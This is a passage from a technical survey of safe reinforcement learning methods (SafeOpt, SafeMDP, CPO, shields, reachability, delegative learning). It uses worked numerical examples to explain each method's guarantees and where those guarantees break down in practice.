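Engineers have applied SafeOpt to sequential tasks by treating the choice of controller settings for a whole run as one decision. For example, they have used it to tune the controller of a small four-rotor drone. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) points out that the resulting policies suit only one task and that the system has to be reset between runs.

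### A safe cell can still be a trap

A doctor can choose any dose directly, but a rover has to drive through one place to get to another. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause dealt with this constraint in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that the rover's moves are deterministic and that their results are known, but it is not given which states are safe.

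Before SafeMDP adds a state to the set it may visit, the state has to meet three conditions:

1. The state's safety value is above the threshold, judging by measurements in the current set and the Lipschitz constant.
2. The rover can reach it in one move from the current set.
3. The rover can get back to the current set through states that also meet the first condition.

Suppose a rover starts in cell 2 of a row of five. A cell is safe if its value is at least 0, and the values of neighbouring cells differ by at most 3. The rover can move one cell left or right, except that it cannot climb out of cell 1, which lies below a ledge.

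| Cell | True value | Lowest value the rover cannot rule out | Way back? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | No | Excluded as a trap |
| 2 | 4 | 3.5 | Start | Visited |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 before the visit, 1.5 after | Yes | Visited |
| 4 | −1 | −1.5 | Yes | Excluded as possibly unsafe |
| 5 | 1 | −4.5 | Only through cell 4 | Excluded |

Measurements in cell 2 show that its value is at least 3.5, so cells 1 and 3 must both be at least 0.5. SafeOpt would accept both, because it doesn't check whether the rover could get stuck. SafeMDP accepts only cell 3. From there, the rover cannot rule out a value of −1.5 in cell 4, so it stops. It would have stopped even if the true value of cell 4 were 0.5, because an exact measurement of 2 in cell 3 would still allow a value of −1 in cell 4.

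The theorem guarantees "complete" exploration only of the states a learner could certify as safe in this way. With probability at least 1−δ, every state along the rover's path is safe, and after a finite number of measurements the rover has found all the states it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. This guarantee covers the entire path, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel's covered each plan separately.

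The theorem requires a band of √βₜ standard deviations on each side of the prediction, where βₜ = 2B + 300γₜ ln³(t/δ). At the tenth measurement, with δ = 5% and γₜ only 1, that is more than 200 standard deviations, which is too wide to certify much in practice.

Turchetta and colleagues therefore set β to 2 in their experiment, which gives a band of 1.4 standard deviations. If the model is right, a move whose lower limit is exactly at the threshold has about an 8% chance of being unsafe. They say they chose this value to aim for safety in each round, not over the whole run.

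The experiment used real elevation data for a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the safety threshold was a more cautious 25 degrees. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move. Without the return condition, the rover soon got stuck. With the return condition but no safety threshold, it crossed the edge of a crater and attempted an unsafe move. A third version was safe but did not consider which measurements would enlarge the safe set, and it explored only a small part of the area.

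The result shows both conditions are necessary, but it comes from a single map. Turchetta and colleagues also had to tune the model's settings to make exploration safe and useful, which would be difficult on terrain that nobody has mapped.

### When the effects of actions are unknown

A hospital does not know exactly how each dose will change a patient's state, so it cannot use known transitions to check for a way back. Berkenkamp and colleagues replace the known transitions with a Gaussian-process model of the dynamics, the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action. They assume that the true dynamics are deterministic and that a rough model is available from the start.

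They define safety by a region of attraction, a set of states from which the policy always returns the system to its goal without letting it leave the set. To find one, they use a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If the policy lowers v at every step from every state with v(x) ≤ c, except the goal, those states form a region of attraction. Checking one step from each state is therefore enough to guarantee safety for runs of any length.

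For example, let x be the difference between a patient's glucose and the target, and let v(x) = x². Suppose that, according to the model, the next difference will be 0.7 to 0.9 times the current one if x is within 20 mg/dl of zero, and 0.7 to 1.2 times if it is further away. Inside the 20 mg/dl range, v falls by at least 19% at every step, so the patient stays in the range and approaches the target. Outside it, the patient might move further away. More data from near the edge might narrow the multiplier to between 0.7 and 0.95 for differences up to 30 mg/dl, which would extend the certified region to 30 mg/dl.

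Because a computer cannot check infinitely many states, the algorithm checks a grid and requires an extra decrease in v to account for the states between grid points. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 checks and four need 100 million.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1−δ, every region the algorithm certifies lies inside the policy's true region of attraction. It assumes a known Lyapunov function, known Lipschitz constants and a valid confidence band for the dynamics. The learner also needs a starting policy that works near the goal. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) had already shown how to learn such a region through experiments without leaving it. Berkenkamp and colleagues added a way to improve the policy at the same time. In simulation, their algorithm trained a neural network to balance an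 inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over without constant correction, and the pole never fell.

Their theory lets the learner take measurements at any safe state it chooses. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) object that this requires manually resetting the system at every time step. Doctors, for example, cannot put a patient into a chosen state to see what a dose does.

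### Staying under a cost limit in every plausible model

Three later algorithms need neither a grid nor a Lyapunov function, and they allow the system's responses to be random. Their safety requirement is weaker than SafeMDP's. As in a constrained MDP, each policy used during learning must keep the expected total cost of a run at or below a limit d.

All three algorithms keep a set of plausible models that, with high probability, contains the true dynamics. If it does, a policy that stays under the cost limit in every plausible model also stays under it in reality.

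*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) starts from a set of policies known to be safe. For a fixed number of runs, the algorithm picks the safe policy that leads to the states where its model is least certain. The data from these runs shrinks the set of plausible models, so more policies can be certified as safe. The algorithm tries to maximise reward only after these runs.

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, every policy used during learning meets the limit and the final policy is close to the best one the learner could safely reach. Their bound on the number of runs includes the horizon to the sixth power, so doubling the length of a run makes the bound at least 64 times larger. ActSafe may also earn very little reward during the exploration phase.

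Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a cautious prior policy, such as one trained in a simulator. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come if the prior policy took over right after that action. If the total reaches the limit, the prior policy acts instead.

Suppose the limit is 10 and a run has already used 6 of it, ignoring discounting. If the forecast after the new action is 3, the total is 9 and the action goes ahead. If the forecast is 5, the total is 11 and the prior policy takes over. The learner trains in its own model of the world, where a run ends whenever the prior policy would step in. This favors policies that are better than the prior and safe enough to avoid interruption.

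Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, every run meets the expected-cost limit and total regret grows more slowly than the number of runs. The average regret per run therefore shrinks towards zero during learning, whereas ActSafe's theorem covers only the reward of the final policy.

The proof assumes that, from every state, the prior policy's expected future cost is no higher than the best policy's. In the dosing example, the physician must be able to take over safely even in states that their own treatment never produces. SOOPER makes its forecast pessimistic by adding a penalty for model uncertainty at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, noise of 0.1, β = 2 and costs of at most 1, the theorem's penalty is about 5,900 times the uncertainty. Even an uncertainty of 0.001 at every step would add 5.9 to each step's cost, so the learner needs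 an extremely accurate model before it can depart from the prior policy.

Computing the worst case over all plausible models is usually intractable. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead draw M random models from the Gaussian process and require the policy to stay under the limit in each of them. If M is large enough, at least one of the models is within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics with probability 1−δ. The required number is

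M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p), with p = exp(−d_x(B²/2 + φ(ζ))),

where d_x is the number of state variables and φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. With four variables, δ = 5% and B = 2, the theorem requires at least 8,900 models, even if φ(ζ) is zero. With B = 3, it requires nearly 200 million. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

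Because even the closest sample is slightly wrong, they also tighten the cost limit by

(ζ√d_x / σ_w) · T² · C_max,

where σ_w is the size of the random noise in the system and C_max the largest cost of one step. The T² arises as in the bound for imitation learning, because the sampled model and the real system can part ways at any of the T steps. With 100 steps, four variables, noise of 0.1 and costs of at most 1, the tightening is 200,000ζ. Keeping it below 1 requires a sample that is accurate to 0.000005.

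Under these conditions, every policy used during learning meets the original limit with probability at least 1−2δ. The algorithm also requires each new policy to visit sufficiently uncertain states, and it stops exploring when no safe policy can do so. At that point, its policy is nearly optimal among those it could reach by a continuous series of safe changes.

### Who knows how smooth the world is?

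Most of these proofs require the user to know B, the limit on the function's norm. Fiedler and colleagues argue that, except in trivial cases, nobody currently knows how to derive B from realistic prior knowledge.

Finite data can give a lower bound on the norm but not an upper bound, because the norm depends on the whole function, including the parts that nobody has tested. With a standard choice of model, a single smooth bump of height 1 has a norm of 1, and ten such bumps far apart have a norm of about 3.2. Tests of doses between 3 and 5 units cannot rule out a sharp drop in glucose at 8 units, which would add to the norm.

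Fiedler and colleagues also reported that, to their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the theoretical β with a convenient number, often 2, 3 or 4. To test the effect on safety, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a randomly generated function. When β was 2, SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe input in 2,862 runs. When they computed β properly, using the true norm of 10 and δ = 1%, it tried none. When they gave the algorithm a norm of 2.5 instead, 1,338 runs were unsafe, over 13 times the guaranteed maximum rate.

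Choosing a very large B does not solve the problem. The band becomes so wide that the algorithm may be unable to certify anything new, and users cannot tell which values are large enough.

Their remedy, LoSBO, doesn't use the norm for safety. It relies on the Lipschitz constant L and a known limit E on the measurement error. After a reading y at dose x, it certifies a new dose x′ if

y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h.

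In the earlier dosing example, suppose a reading at 4 units is 115, the reading can be wrong by at most E = 5, and one more unit lowers glucose by at most L = 40. The lowest possible value at 5 units is then 115 − 5 − 40 = 70, which is just safe. If L and E are correct, LoSBO never tries an unsafe dose. A physician can also more easily say how much one unit might lower a patient's glucose than estimate an abstract norm. But LoSBO comes with no proof that it eventually explores everything it safely could, and repeated readings at the same dose cannot average out the error.

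Its approach is also harder to extend to sequences. If small differences between states can grow by 10% at each step, an error in the first step can be almost 14,000 times larger after 100 steps. Vignola and colleagues assume Gaussian noise partly for this reason. They note that a version of their analysis based on Lipschitz continuity would need exponentially more data as the horizon grows.

Other researchers have tried to estimate the norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does so separately for different regions, so the algorithm can be less cautious where the function is smooth. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) repeated the criticism a few months later, concluding that SafeOpt-type algorithms whose safety depends on a limit on the norm cannot currently be guaranteed safe in practice. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak,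 Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) then gave statistical guarantees for its estimate of the norm, proved that the resulting algorithm is safe, and tested it in simulators and on a real inverted pendulum.

These replies remove the need to guess a number, but a guarantee for an estimated norm still has to assume that a sharp drop in the function away from the measured points is unlikely or impossible, because no finite set of measurements can rule one out.

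The criticism also applies to ActSafe, SOOPER and the sampling-based method. Their theorems assume a bound on the norm of each state variable's dynamics, which is even harder to judge than a bound for a single safety function.

### Neural networks and a real car

Gaussian processes become impractical with large amounts of data or with camera images as input. For such tasks, researchers train an ensemble of several neural networks to learn the same dynamics and measure uncertainty by how much the networks' predictions disagree. Wendl and colleagues used ensembles in all their experiments.

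| Test | Model | Repetitions | Safety during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe, simulated pendulum and cart-pole | Gaussian process | 10 runs of learning per task | No cost incurred |
| ActSafe, simulated robot with camera | Ensemble | 10 random seeds | Far fewer violations than other methods, after an unsafe warm-up |
| SOOPER, five simulated tasks | Ensemble | 5 random seeds | Limit kept in all tasks |
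| SOOPER, real race car | Ensemble | 5 random seeds | Limit kept |
| Sampling-based method, simulated pendulum and cart-pole | Gaussian process | 5 random seeds | Limit kept |
| Sampling-based method, real race car | Ensemble | 3 random seeds | Limit kept |

The tests with Gaussian processes show that pessimism matters for safety. As et al. and Vignola et al. also tried versions that planned only with the average model, and these broke the safety constraints. In the ActSafe test, pessimism also lowered the final reward compared with the unsafe versions.

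The safety theorems no longer apply with ensembles, because they require the true dynamics to lie within the model's uncertainty bounds with probability 1−δ. Nobody has proved this for bounds based on the disagreement between neural networks. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, especially about states the data do not cover. The proof for the sampling-based method also relies on how likely a random draw from a Gaussian process is to land near the truth, and an ensemble gives no such probability. Wendl and colleagues report that their uncertainty estimates were reliable in experiments on their own tasks.

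ActSafe's camera tests also began with 200,000 steps without regard for safety, because untrained networks cannot identify danger. These steps made up less than 5% of all the data, and in robotics they could be supervised. A hospital would have to use a simulator or existing records instead.

Both hardware tests used a remote-controlled race car, controlled by 60 decisions a second, that has to reach a goal behind tyres without hitting them. SOOPER started with a prior policy from a simulator and, after learning on the real car, earned roughly twice that policy's reward. Vignola and colleagues started from recorded drives of the real car and measured cost as the kinetic energy lost in collisions. Their method improved on its starting policy, while a version that used only the ensemble's average forecast of cost had higher costs during training.

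The car tests are too small to check a confidence level such as 95%. An algorithm that broke the limit in 45% of training attempts would still have a 5% chance of completing five attempts without a violation. The tests also reset the car before each run. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both name learning without resets as an open problem, along with guarantees for individual states instead of average costs.

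## From 2017: constrained deep learning and shields

Neural networks can control robots with dozens of joints, but few of the earlier guarantees apply to them. In 2017, researchers proposed two ways to address this. One trains a network under a limit on expected cost and restricts how far each update can change its behaviour. The other blocks dangerous actions before they take effect, without restricting how the network learns.

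### What a small change can cost

Suppose a hospital wants to improve a policy that stays under its cost limit. Estimating a new policy's cost from data gathered under the current one, called off-policy evaluation, takes a great deal of data over long horizons. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by judging the new policy's actions only in states that the current policy visits. It then bounds the resulting error, as Kakade and Langford had done for mixtures of policies.

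Let J(π) be the expected discounted cost of a policy π. The cost advantage A(s, a) is the extra cost of taking action a once in state s and then returning to the current policy. D(s) measures how differently the two policies act in state s. Moving one percentage point of probability from one dose to another, for example, gives D(s) = 0.01. For any new policy π′,

J(π′) ≤ J(π) + E[A(s, a)] / (1−γ) + 2γε E[D(s)] / (1−γ)².

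The averages are over states the current policy visits and actions the new policy takes there. ε is the largest absolute value of the new policy's average advantage in any state.

The second term is the change in cost if the mix of states stayed the same, and the third allows for changes in that mix. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and an average D(s) of 0.01, the third term is 19.8. If each step costs at most 1, the largest possible total is 100, so changing about one decision in a hundred makes the third term about a fifth of that total.

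An update that keeps the right-hand side below the limit d is certain to respect the limit, but such updates are too small to be practical. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) therefore drops the third term. Instead, it requires the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two policies, to be at most a step size κ. The guarantee becomes

J(π_new) ≤ d + √(2κ) · ε · γ/(1−γ)².

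(Achiam and colleagues write δ for κ, which is not a failure probability.)

For γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1−γ)² is 9,900. With κ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the new policy could exceed the limit by 140, which is more than the largest possible total cost. Keeping the excess below 1 would require a step size κ of about 0.0000005. The denominator is squared for the same reason that the bound for imitation learning contains T².

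### What the implemented algorithm checks

The program Achiam and colleagues ran is not guaranteed to satisfy even this loose bound. It replaces the cost constraint with a linear approximation around the current policy and the divergence with a quadratic one. It also estimates both from a batch of trajectories, while the theorem uses exact averages. The program checks the constraints again before accepting an update, but with the same kind of estimates. The theorem does not account for sampling error, so it gives no confidence level 1−δ.

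Achiam and colleagues expect some updates to violate the constraint. When no update within the allowed step size would satisfy it, the algorithm ignores reward and only reduces cost. They also add a safety margin in most of their tests. A learned model predicts the chance of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and the algorithm adds that chance to the cost.

They tested CPO on simulated robots with up to 102 state variables. In one task, a robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. In another, it collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the average cost close to the limit in every task, and almost exactly at it in the simplest ones. An unconstrained algorithm broke the limits, which shows that the constraints mattered.

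### Penalties that adjust during training

The Lagrangian method, which Achiam and colleagues used for comparison, subtracts ν times the cost from the reward and changes ν after each update:

ν_new = max(0, ν + α(J(π) − d)),

where α is a learning rate. The penalty rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. Suppose the limit is 25, the policy's cost is 45 and α is 0.01. Each update then adds 0.2 to ν. If the policy needs a penalty of 2 before it becomes safe, and its cost stays at 45 until then, it spends ten updates over the limit. A penalty that starts at zero cannot rise at all until the policy has broken the limit.

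This happened with a simulated four-legged robot. It stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, around the 350th update, when its cost began to rise faster than the penalty could adjust. Starting with a penalty of 1,000 kept a simpler robot safe but could greatly reduce its reward. Fixed penalties were also hard to choose. For the four-legged robot, a penalty of 1 led to very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

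### A cost budget for every state

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the Lagrangian method makes a policy safe only once training has converged. Their alternative gives each state s a budget L(s), the most cost the policy may expect from there to the end of the run. The budget at the start is at most d, and in every state the policy must satisfy

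expected cost now + expected budget in the next state ≤ L(s).

Summing these inequalities over a run cancels the intermediate budgets, so the expected total cost is at most the starting value of L, which is at most d. L is a Lyapunov function, like the one Berkenkamp and colleagues used for stability, but it tracks remaining cost instead of distance from a goal.

The budgets come from a policy that already meets the limit. Suppose physicians' treatment causes an average of 10 severe lows over 1,000 days, spread evenly, and the limit is 25. Dividing the spare 15 equally allows an extra 0.015 per day. A patient with 500 days left then has a budget of 5 + 7.5 = 12.5. If the patient's condition does not change, the next day's budget is 12.475, so today's dose may cause up to 0.025 severe lows on average. A dose that tends to leave the patient in a worse condition raises tomorrow's budget, because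 more lows would be expected under the physicians' treatment from there, and this makes today's allowance smaller.

The algorithm finds the best policy within these budgets by solving a small linear program for each state, then recomputes the budgets from the new policy. Chow and colleagues prove that if the first policy meets the limit, every later one does too, and that performance never gets worse. The proof assumes that expected costs and transitions are known exactly. For unknown environments, they use learned estimates instead, and an error in the estimated budget can put the policy over the limit. The budgets may also exclude the best policy that meets the limit. Chow and colleagues show that suitable budgets include it if the first policy is close enough to it, but checking this requires estimating the distance between the two.

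### When the limit is zero

Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks with separate reward and cost signals, is a common benchmark for these methods. Experiments on it often allow a total cost of 25. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) argues that such a limit suits wear or energy use but makes no sense for collisions with people, and sets the limit to zero. Because costs cannot be negative, an expected cost of zero means that the chance of any violation is zero.

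CPO can get stuck under this limit. Suppose a robot can enter a room that contains a reward, but one of the two actions inside may cause an accident. The best policy enters and takes the harmless action. A robot that still behaves partly at random has a positive expected cost, so CPO makes the update that reduces cost fastest. Entering less often reduces the cost, so this update lowers the probability of entering, and CPO never raises it again. If the robot enters half of the time at first, its reward can never exceed half of what it could safely get.

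SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction β of the largest cost reduction available within the step size. If the current cost is 10, the lowest reachable cost is 8 and β is 0.7, the new policy's cost must be at most 8.6. Within that limit, the update can also increase reward. In the robot example, it can teach the robot to avoid the harmful action inside the room.

Wagner and colleagues prove that for β below 1 in a finite MDP, the idealised update converges to the lowest possible cost and to the highest reward among policies with that cost. The implemented version uses gradients and is guaranteed only to reduce cost when the step is sufficiently small. They report high reward and high safety on Safety Gymnasium. They assume that training happens in a simulator, so the zero limit applies to the finished policy and not to accidents during training.

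Instead of setting a cost limit, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, discourage violations by treating each one as if it might end the run. Once violations total G, the learner keeps only a fraction exp(−λG) of its reward. With λ = 0.1, a total of 7 roughly halves the reward.

This works well when, for example, violations are signs of a failing gait, but it can hide very large harms. Suppose 95% of runs have no violations and the other 5% have 50 each. If the bad runs had 5,000 each instead, the average fraction would stay at about 95%, but the average number of violations per run would rise from 2.5 to 250. Milosevic and colleagues prove that this average can grow without limit while the survival probability stays the same. They find that the distribution of accumulated violations predicts on which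 Safety Gymnasium tasks their method balances reward and violations well. They also state that the method gives no hard guarantee for individual actions.

### What an average over ten training runs can show

Researchers usually test these algorithms by training repeatedly with different random seeds and reporting the average reward and cost. Achiam and colleagues used five seeds for the simplest robot and ten for the others. The average is a fair test of a constraint on expected cost, but it can hide a policy that far exceeds the limit. For example, if nine policies have a cost of 0 and the tenth has a cost of 200, the average is 20, which meets a limit of 25. A hospital would use only one of the ten policies, and it could be the one with a cost of 200.

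Few seeds also make it easy to miss an unreliable algorithm, as in the race-car tests. If one training run in ten produces a dangerous policy, there is a 35% chance that ten runs will produce none. Longer tests of each policy do not solve this problem, because all the test episodes from one run test the same policy. Benchmarks can show which algorithms keep costs low on average, but claims about rare harm require far more episodes or a proof.

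### Blocking actions before they take effect

A shield is a separate program that checks each action a learner proposes and replaces any that could lead to harm. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute shields from a precise statement of what must never happen and an abstraction, which is a simplified model of the parts of the environment that matter for safety.

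For example, a cart moves along a row of six squares with a cliff beyond square 6. At each step, the cart can raise its speed by 1, lower it by 1 or leave it unchanged, and then it moves as many squares as its new speed. The shield must keep the cart from going over the cliff.

Suppose the cart is on square 1 at speed 2 and the learner proposes to accelerate, which would take the cart to square 4 at speed 3. A shield that checks only the next step would allow this, because square 4 is on solid ground. But the cart could then no longer avoid the cliff. Even if it braked at every later step, it would move to square 6, the last safe square, at speed 2 and then go over the edge at speed 1.

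The shield therefore has to know from which states the cart can still stop.

| Speed | Squares needed to stop | Squares from which it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 to 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 to 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | 6 | None |

A computer can find these states by starting with every state on solid ground and removing those in which every action leads off the cliff. It then removes states in which every action leads to a removed state, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the first round, it removes square 6 at speed 2. In the second, it removes square 4 at speed 3, because braking there leads to square 6 at speed 2. Alshiekh and colleagues call the remaining states the winning region, because they treat the problem as a game against the environment. The shield allows an action only if all its possible outcomes are in this region.

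From square 1 at speed 2, the shield blocks acceleration but allows the other two actions. Keeping the same speed takes the cart to square 3, where it can brake to speed 1 on square 4 and then stop. A short look-ahead is enough if it ends in a state where the system can remain safe indefinitely. Without this condition, a fixed look-ahead can fail whenever stopping takes more steps than it covers.

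Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. When the tank holds 97 litres, opening the valve looks safe for the next second, but up to 6 litres could flow in over three seconds and overflow the tank. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres.

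### Safe with any learner, if the model is right

If the abstraction is correct, every run obeys the safety rule from the first action on, so users do not need to estimate a failure rate from repeated training runs. This holds for any learning algorithm, however badly trained, because the proof does not depend on how the algorithm chooses actions. The shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the abstraction.

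The abstraction can leave out everything unrelated to safety. In the tank example, the learner tries to save energy, but the shield needs no information about the heater's energy use. Alshiekh and colleagues computed this shield in less than a second. In a 9 by 9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured areas without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Only the unshielded learners collected penalties, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In the Atari game Seaquest, a shield prevented violations of two rules without changing the learner's performance.

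The shield usually has to stay on after training. If it replaces a dangerous action with a safe one and the learner receives the safe action's reward, that reward does not discourage the learner from proposing the dangerous action again. Penalizing such proposals discourages them but does not guarantee that they disappear from the final policy.

The guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. In the game, the shield wins if the environment violates the abstraction, because the shield only has to work in environments that match its model. If water could enter the tank at 2.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 100.5. Alshiekh and colleagues used precise models in their grid tests, so those results do not show how shields perform with inaccurate ones. They acknowledge that needing a model is the method's main drawback, but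 argue that without one there is no way to know which actions to block.

A more cautious model makes the guarantee more reliable but blocks more useful actions. Suppose a patient's glucose is 190 mg/dl, the lowest safe level is 70, and one unit of insulin lowers it by 20 to 60, ignoring meals. The shield can allow only 2 units, though a patient whose glucose falls by 20 per unit could safely take 6.

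### Shields that accept a small risk

Probabilistic shields block an action only if the chance of harm is too high. Because risk accumulates, the threshold must account for the length of the run.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) divides a total allowance ε among the steps. As in SOOPER, a backup policy replaces any action after which it could not keep the run safe enough. This backup is trained only to avoid harm, and an action is allowed if the backup's chance of ever reaching an unsafe state afterwards is below the step's allowance. As with ordinary shields, the method works with any learner.

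According to their theorem, the total risk is at most ε if the backup's own risk from the start is below ε and the step allowances add up to no more than ε. These conditions are not quite enough. Suppose ε is 4% and each of two steps has an allowance of 2%. The first step carries an unavoidable 3.9% risk, which the conditions permit. At the second step the backup would be perfectly safe, but the shield lets through an action with a 1.9% risk. The total risk is then 5.7%. The performance-difference lemma shows that the total risk is at most the backup's initial risk plus the step allowances, so the guarantee holds if that sum is at most ε.

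How early the protection starts depends on what the user knows.

| Version | What the user provides | When the safety guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | All transition probabilities | From the first step |
| Model-based | A horizon within which danger shows up | After enough visits to every state and action |
| Model-free | The same horizon | Only once learning has converged |

The model-based version requires on the order of (H/ε′)² · S · ln(AS/δ) visits to each state-action pair, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the horizon and ε′ is smaller than one step's allowance. With 100 states, a horizon of 10 and an allowance of 0.05% per step, this is about 40 billion visits per pair before multiplying by the logarithm and constants. These include visits to the dangerous pairs, which a shield is meant to prevent.

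Goodall and Belardinelli compared the exact version with ProbShield, an earlier method that also needs all transition probabilities.

| Task | Required chance of safety | RECREG: safety, return | ProbShield: safety, return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | 95.1%, −21.4 | 99.0%, −26.0 |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 100%, 1.00 | 97.8%, 0.93 |
| Coloured bombs | 99% | 99.7%, 26.3 | 98.5%, 19.0 |
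| Small Pac-Man | 99% | 99.7%, 0.995 | 99.3%, 0.966 |

RECREG earned more in all four tasks, and each method fell slightly short of the safety requirement in one of them. Shortfalls this small could be due to chance. In 1,000 episodes, a method with a true rate of 96% would score 95.1% or less about 8% of the time.

In a wider comparison on small problems, the alternatives, including CPO and two Lagrangian methods, varied more in safety from task to task, and those that met the requirement often earned less reward. Goodall and Belardinelli also built a neural-network version for Seaquest that scored high with few violations over five seeds. Its safety depends on the accuracy of a learned model, as with the ensembles used on the race car.

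### Learning which states are already lost

For a humanoid robot, the number of states is far too large for the elimination method that works for the cart. Reachability methods instead compute a safety value for each state. Let ℓ(s) be a signal that is positive when the robot is in an unsafe state, such as falling, and more negative the further it is from danger. The value V(s) is the highest signal that will ever occur if the robot continues with its current policy, so

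V(s) = max(ℓ(s), V(next state)).

If the signal over four steps is −0.8, −0.5, −0.1 and 0.4, the value is 0.4 at the first step, so it predicts the fall while the robot still looks stable. The value depends only on the worst moment, whereas an expected total cost would add up many small violations.

Earlier learning methods updated each value from the next state alone, so information about a fall spread back only one step per update. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) instead use the highest signal over a random number of steps, 100 on average in their main setting. They tested the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and in the laboratory, where they pushed the robot or threw balls at it.

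| Test | States before a violation that the method called safe | Same error with one-step updates |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulation | 0.21% | 49.31% |
| Flat ground, real robot | 20.31% | 45.21% |
| Thrown balls, simulation | 6.12% | 60.47% |
| Thrown balls, real robot | 30.54% | 72.20% |

The longer look-ahead helped in every test, but on flat ground its error rate was almost 100 times higher on the real robot than in simulation. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensors made the future harder to predict. A look-ahead of two steps on average did slightly better than the longer one on the real robot on flat ground, with an error rate of 18.77%, but its error rate in simulation was 31.91%.

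The method evaluates a policy and does not choose or replace actions. A positive value means that the current policy will fail, though a better one might still recover. A shield could use these values to decide when a backup should take over, but errors in the values would cause errors in the shield. On the real robot, the shield would not have triggered in about one in five of the states that led to a fall on flat ground.

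## From 2019: errors that cannot be undone, and learners that ask for help

A robot that falls over in a laboratory can get up and collect more data. A shield prevents the fall, but only if someone has modelled the danger in advance. Some learners cannot recover from a mistake and have no such model.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses the "Heaven or Hell" problem to illustrate irreversible errors. A learner has two untried actions. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a state that always gives 0. The learner cannot leave either state.

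The learner has no evidence about which action leads to Heaven. If it takes action 1 with probability p, its expected loss over T steps is (1−p)(T−1) in a world where action 1 leads to Heaven, and p(T−1) in a world where action 2 does. The larger of these losses is at least (T−1)/2 for any p. Over 1,000 steps, every learner therefore has an expected loss of about 500 or more in at least one of the two worlds. Adding a third action that is harmless but gives no reward doesn't help, because a learner that always takes it never reaches Heaven.

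Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming either fresh starts or a way back from every state. With fresh starts, the learner can try action 1 once and lose at most one of 100 runs. Another approach compares the learner with a reference policy only in the states the learner reaches. Every action in Hell gives the same reward, so this comparison counts a learner as perfect once it has gone there.

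Asymptotic optimality, a common goal in the theory of general-purpose learners, uses this kind of comparison. It requires the learner to eventually do as well as possible from wherever it is. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that such a learner has to "try everything" infinitely often. Eventually, every conceivable event either happens or becomes inaccessible to it. One such event is the learner's own destruction, so the learner eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, which they call being incapacitated. The general theorem assumes that the learner never finds a permanent source of near-maximal reward, which would let it stop exploring. For all existing asymptotically optimal agents, the result holds without that assumption.

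A learner that must avoid traps therefore needs information it did not get by trial and error. It can start with a safe policy, as in the constrained problems of the next section, or ask someone for help.

### Delegating, or assuming the worst

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the learner can hand individual decisions to an advisor. It has a finite list of hypotheses about its environment, one of which is true. Each hypothesis is an MDP with finitely many states. The learner updates the probability of each hypothesis as evidence comes in, and delegates when it can't yet tell whether an action is safe.

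The advisor must take only safe actions and must have some chance of taking the best one. Kosoy proved that, under these assumptions, the learner's average regret goes to zero as the discount factor approaches 1, so its performance approaches that of the best policy. The learner can outperform its advisor because each delegated decision reveals a safe action, and the learner can later choose among the safe actions by their rewards. If a physician picks the best dose in some state only 5% of the time, a learner that consults the physician 59 independent times in that state has a 95% chance of seeing the best dose at least once.

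Plaut and colleagues object that the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states. A patient described by ten measurements, each rounded to ten levels, can be in any of ten billion states.

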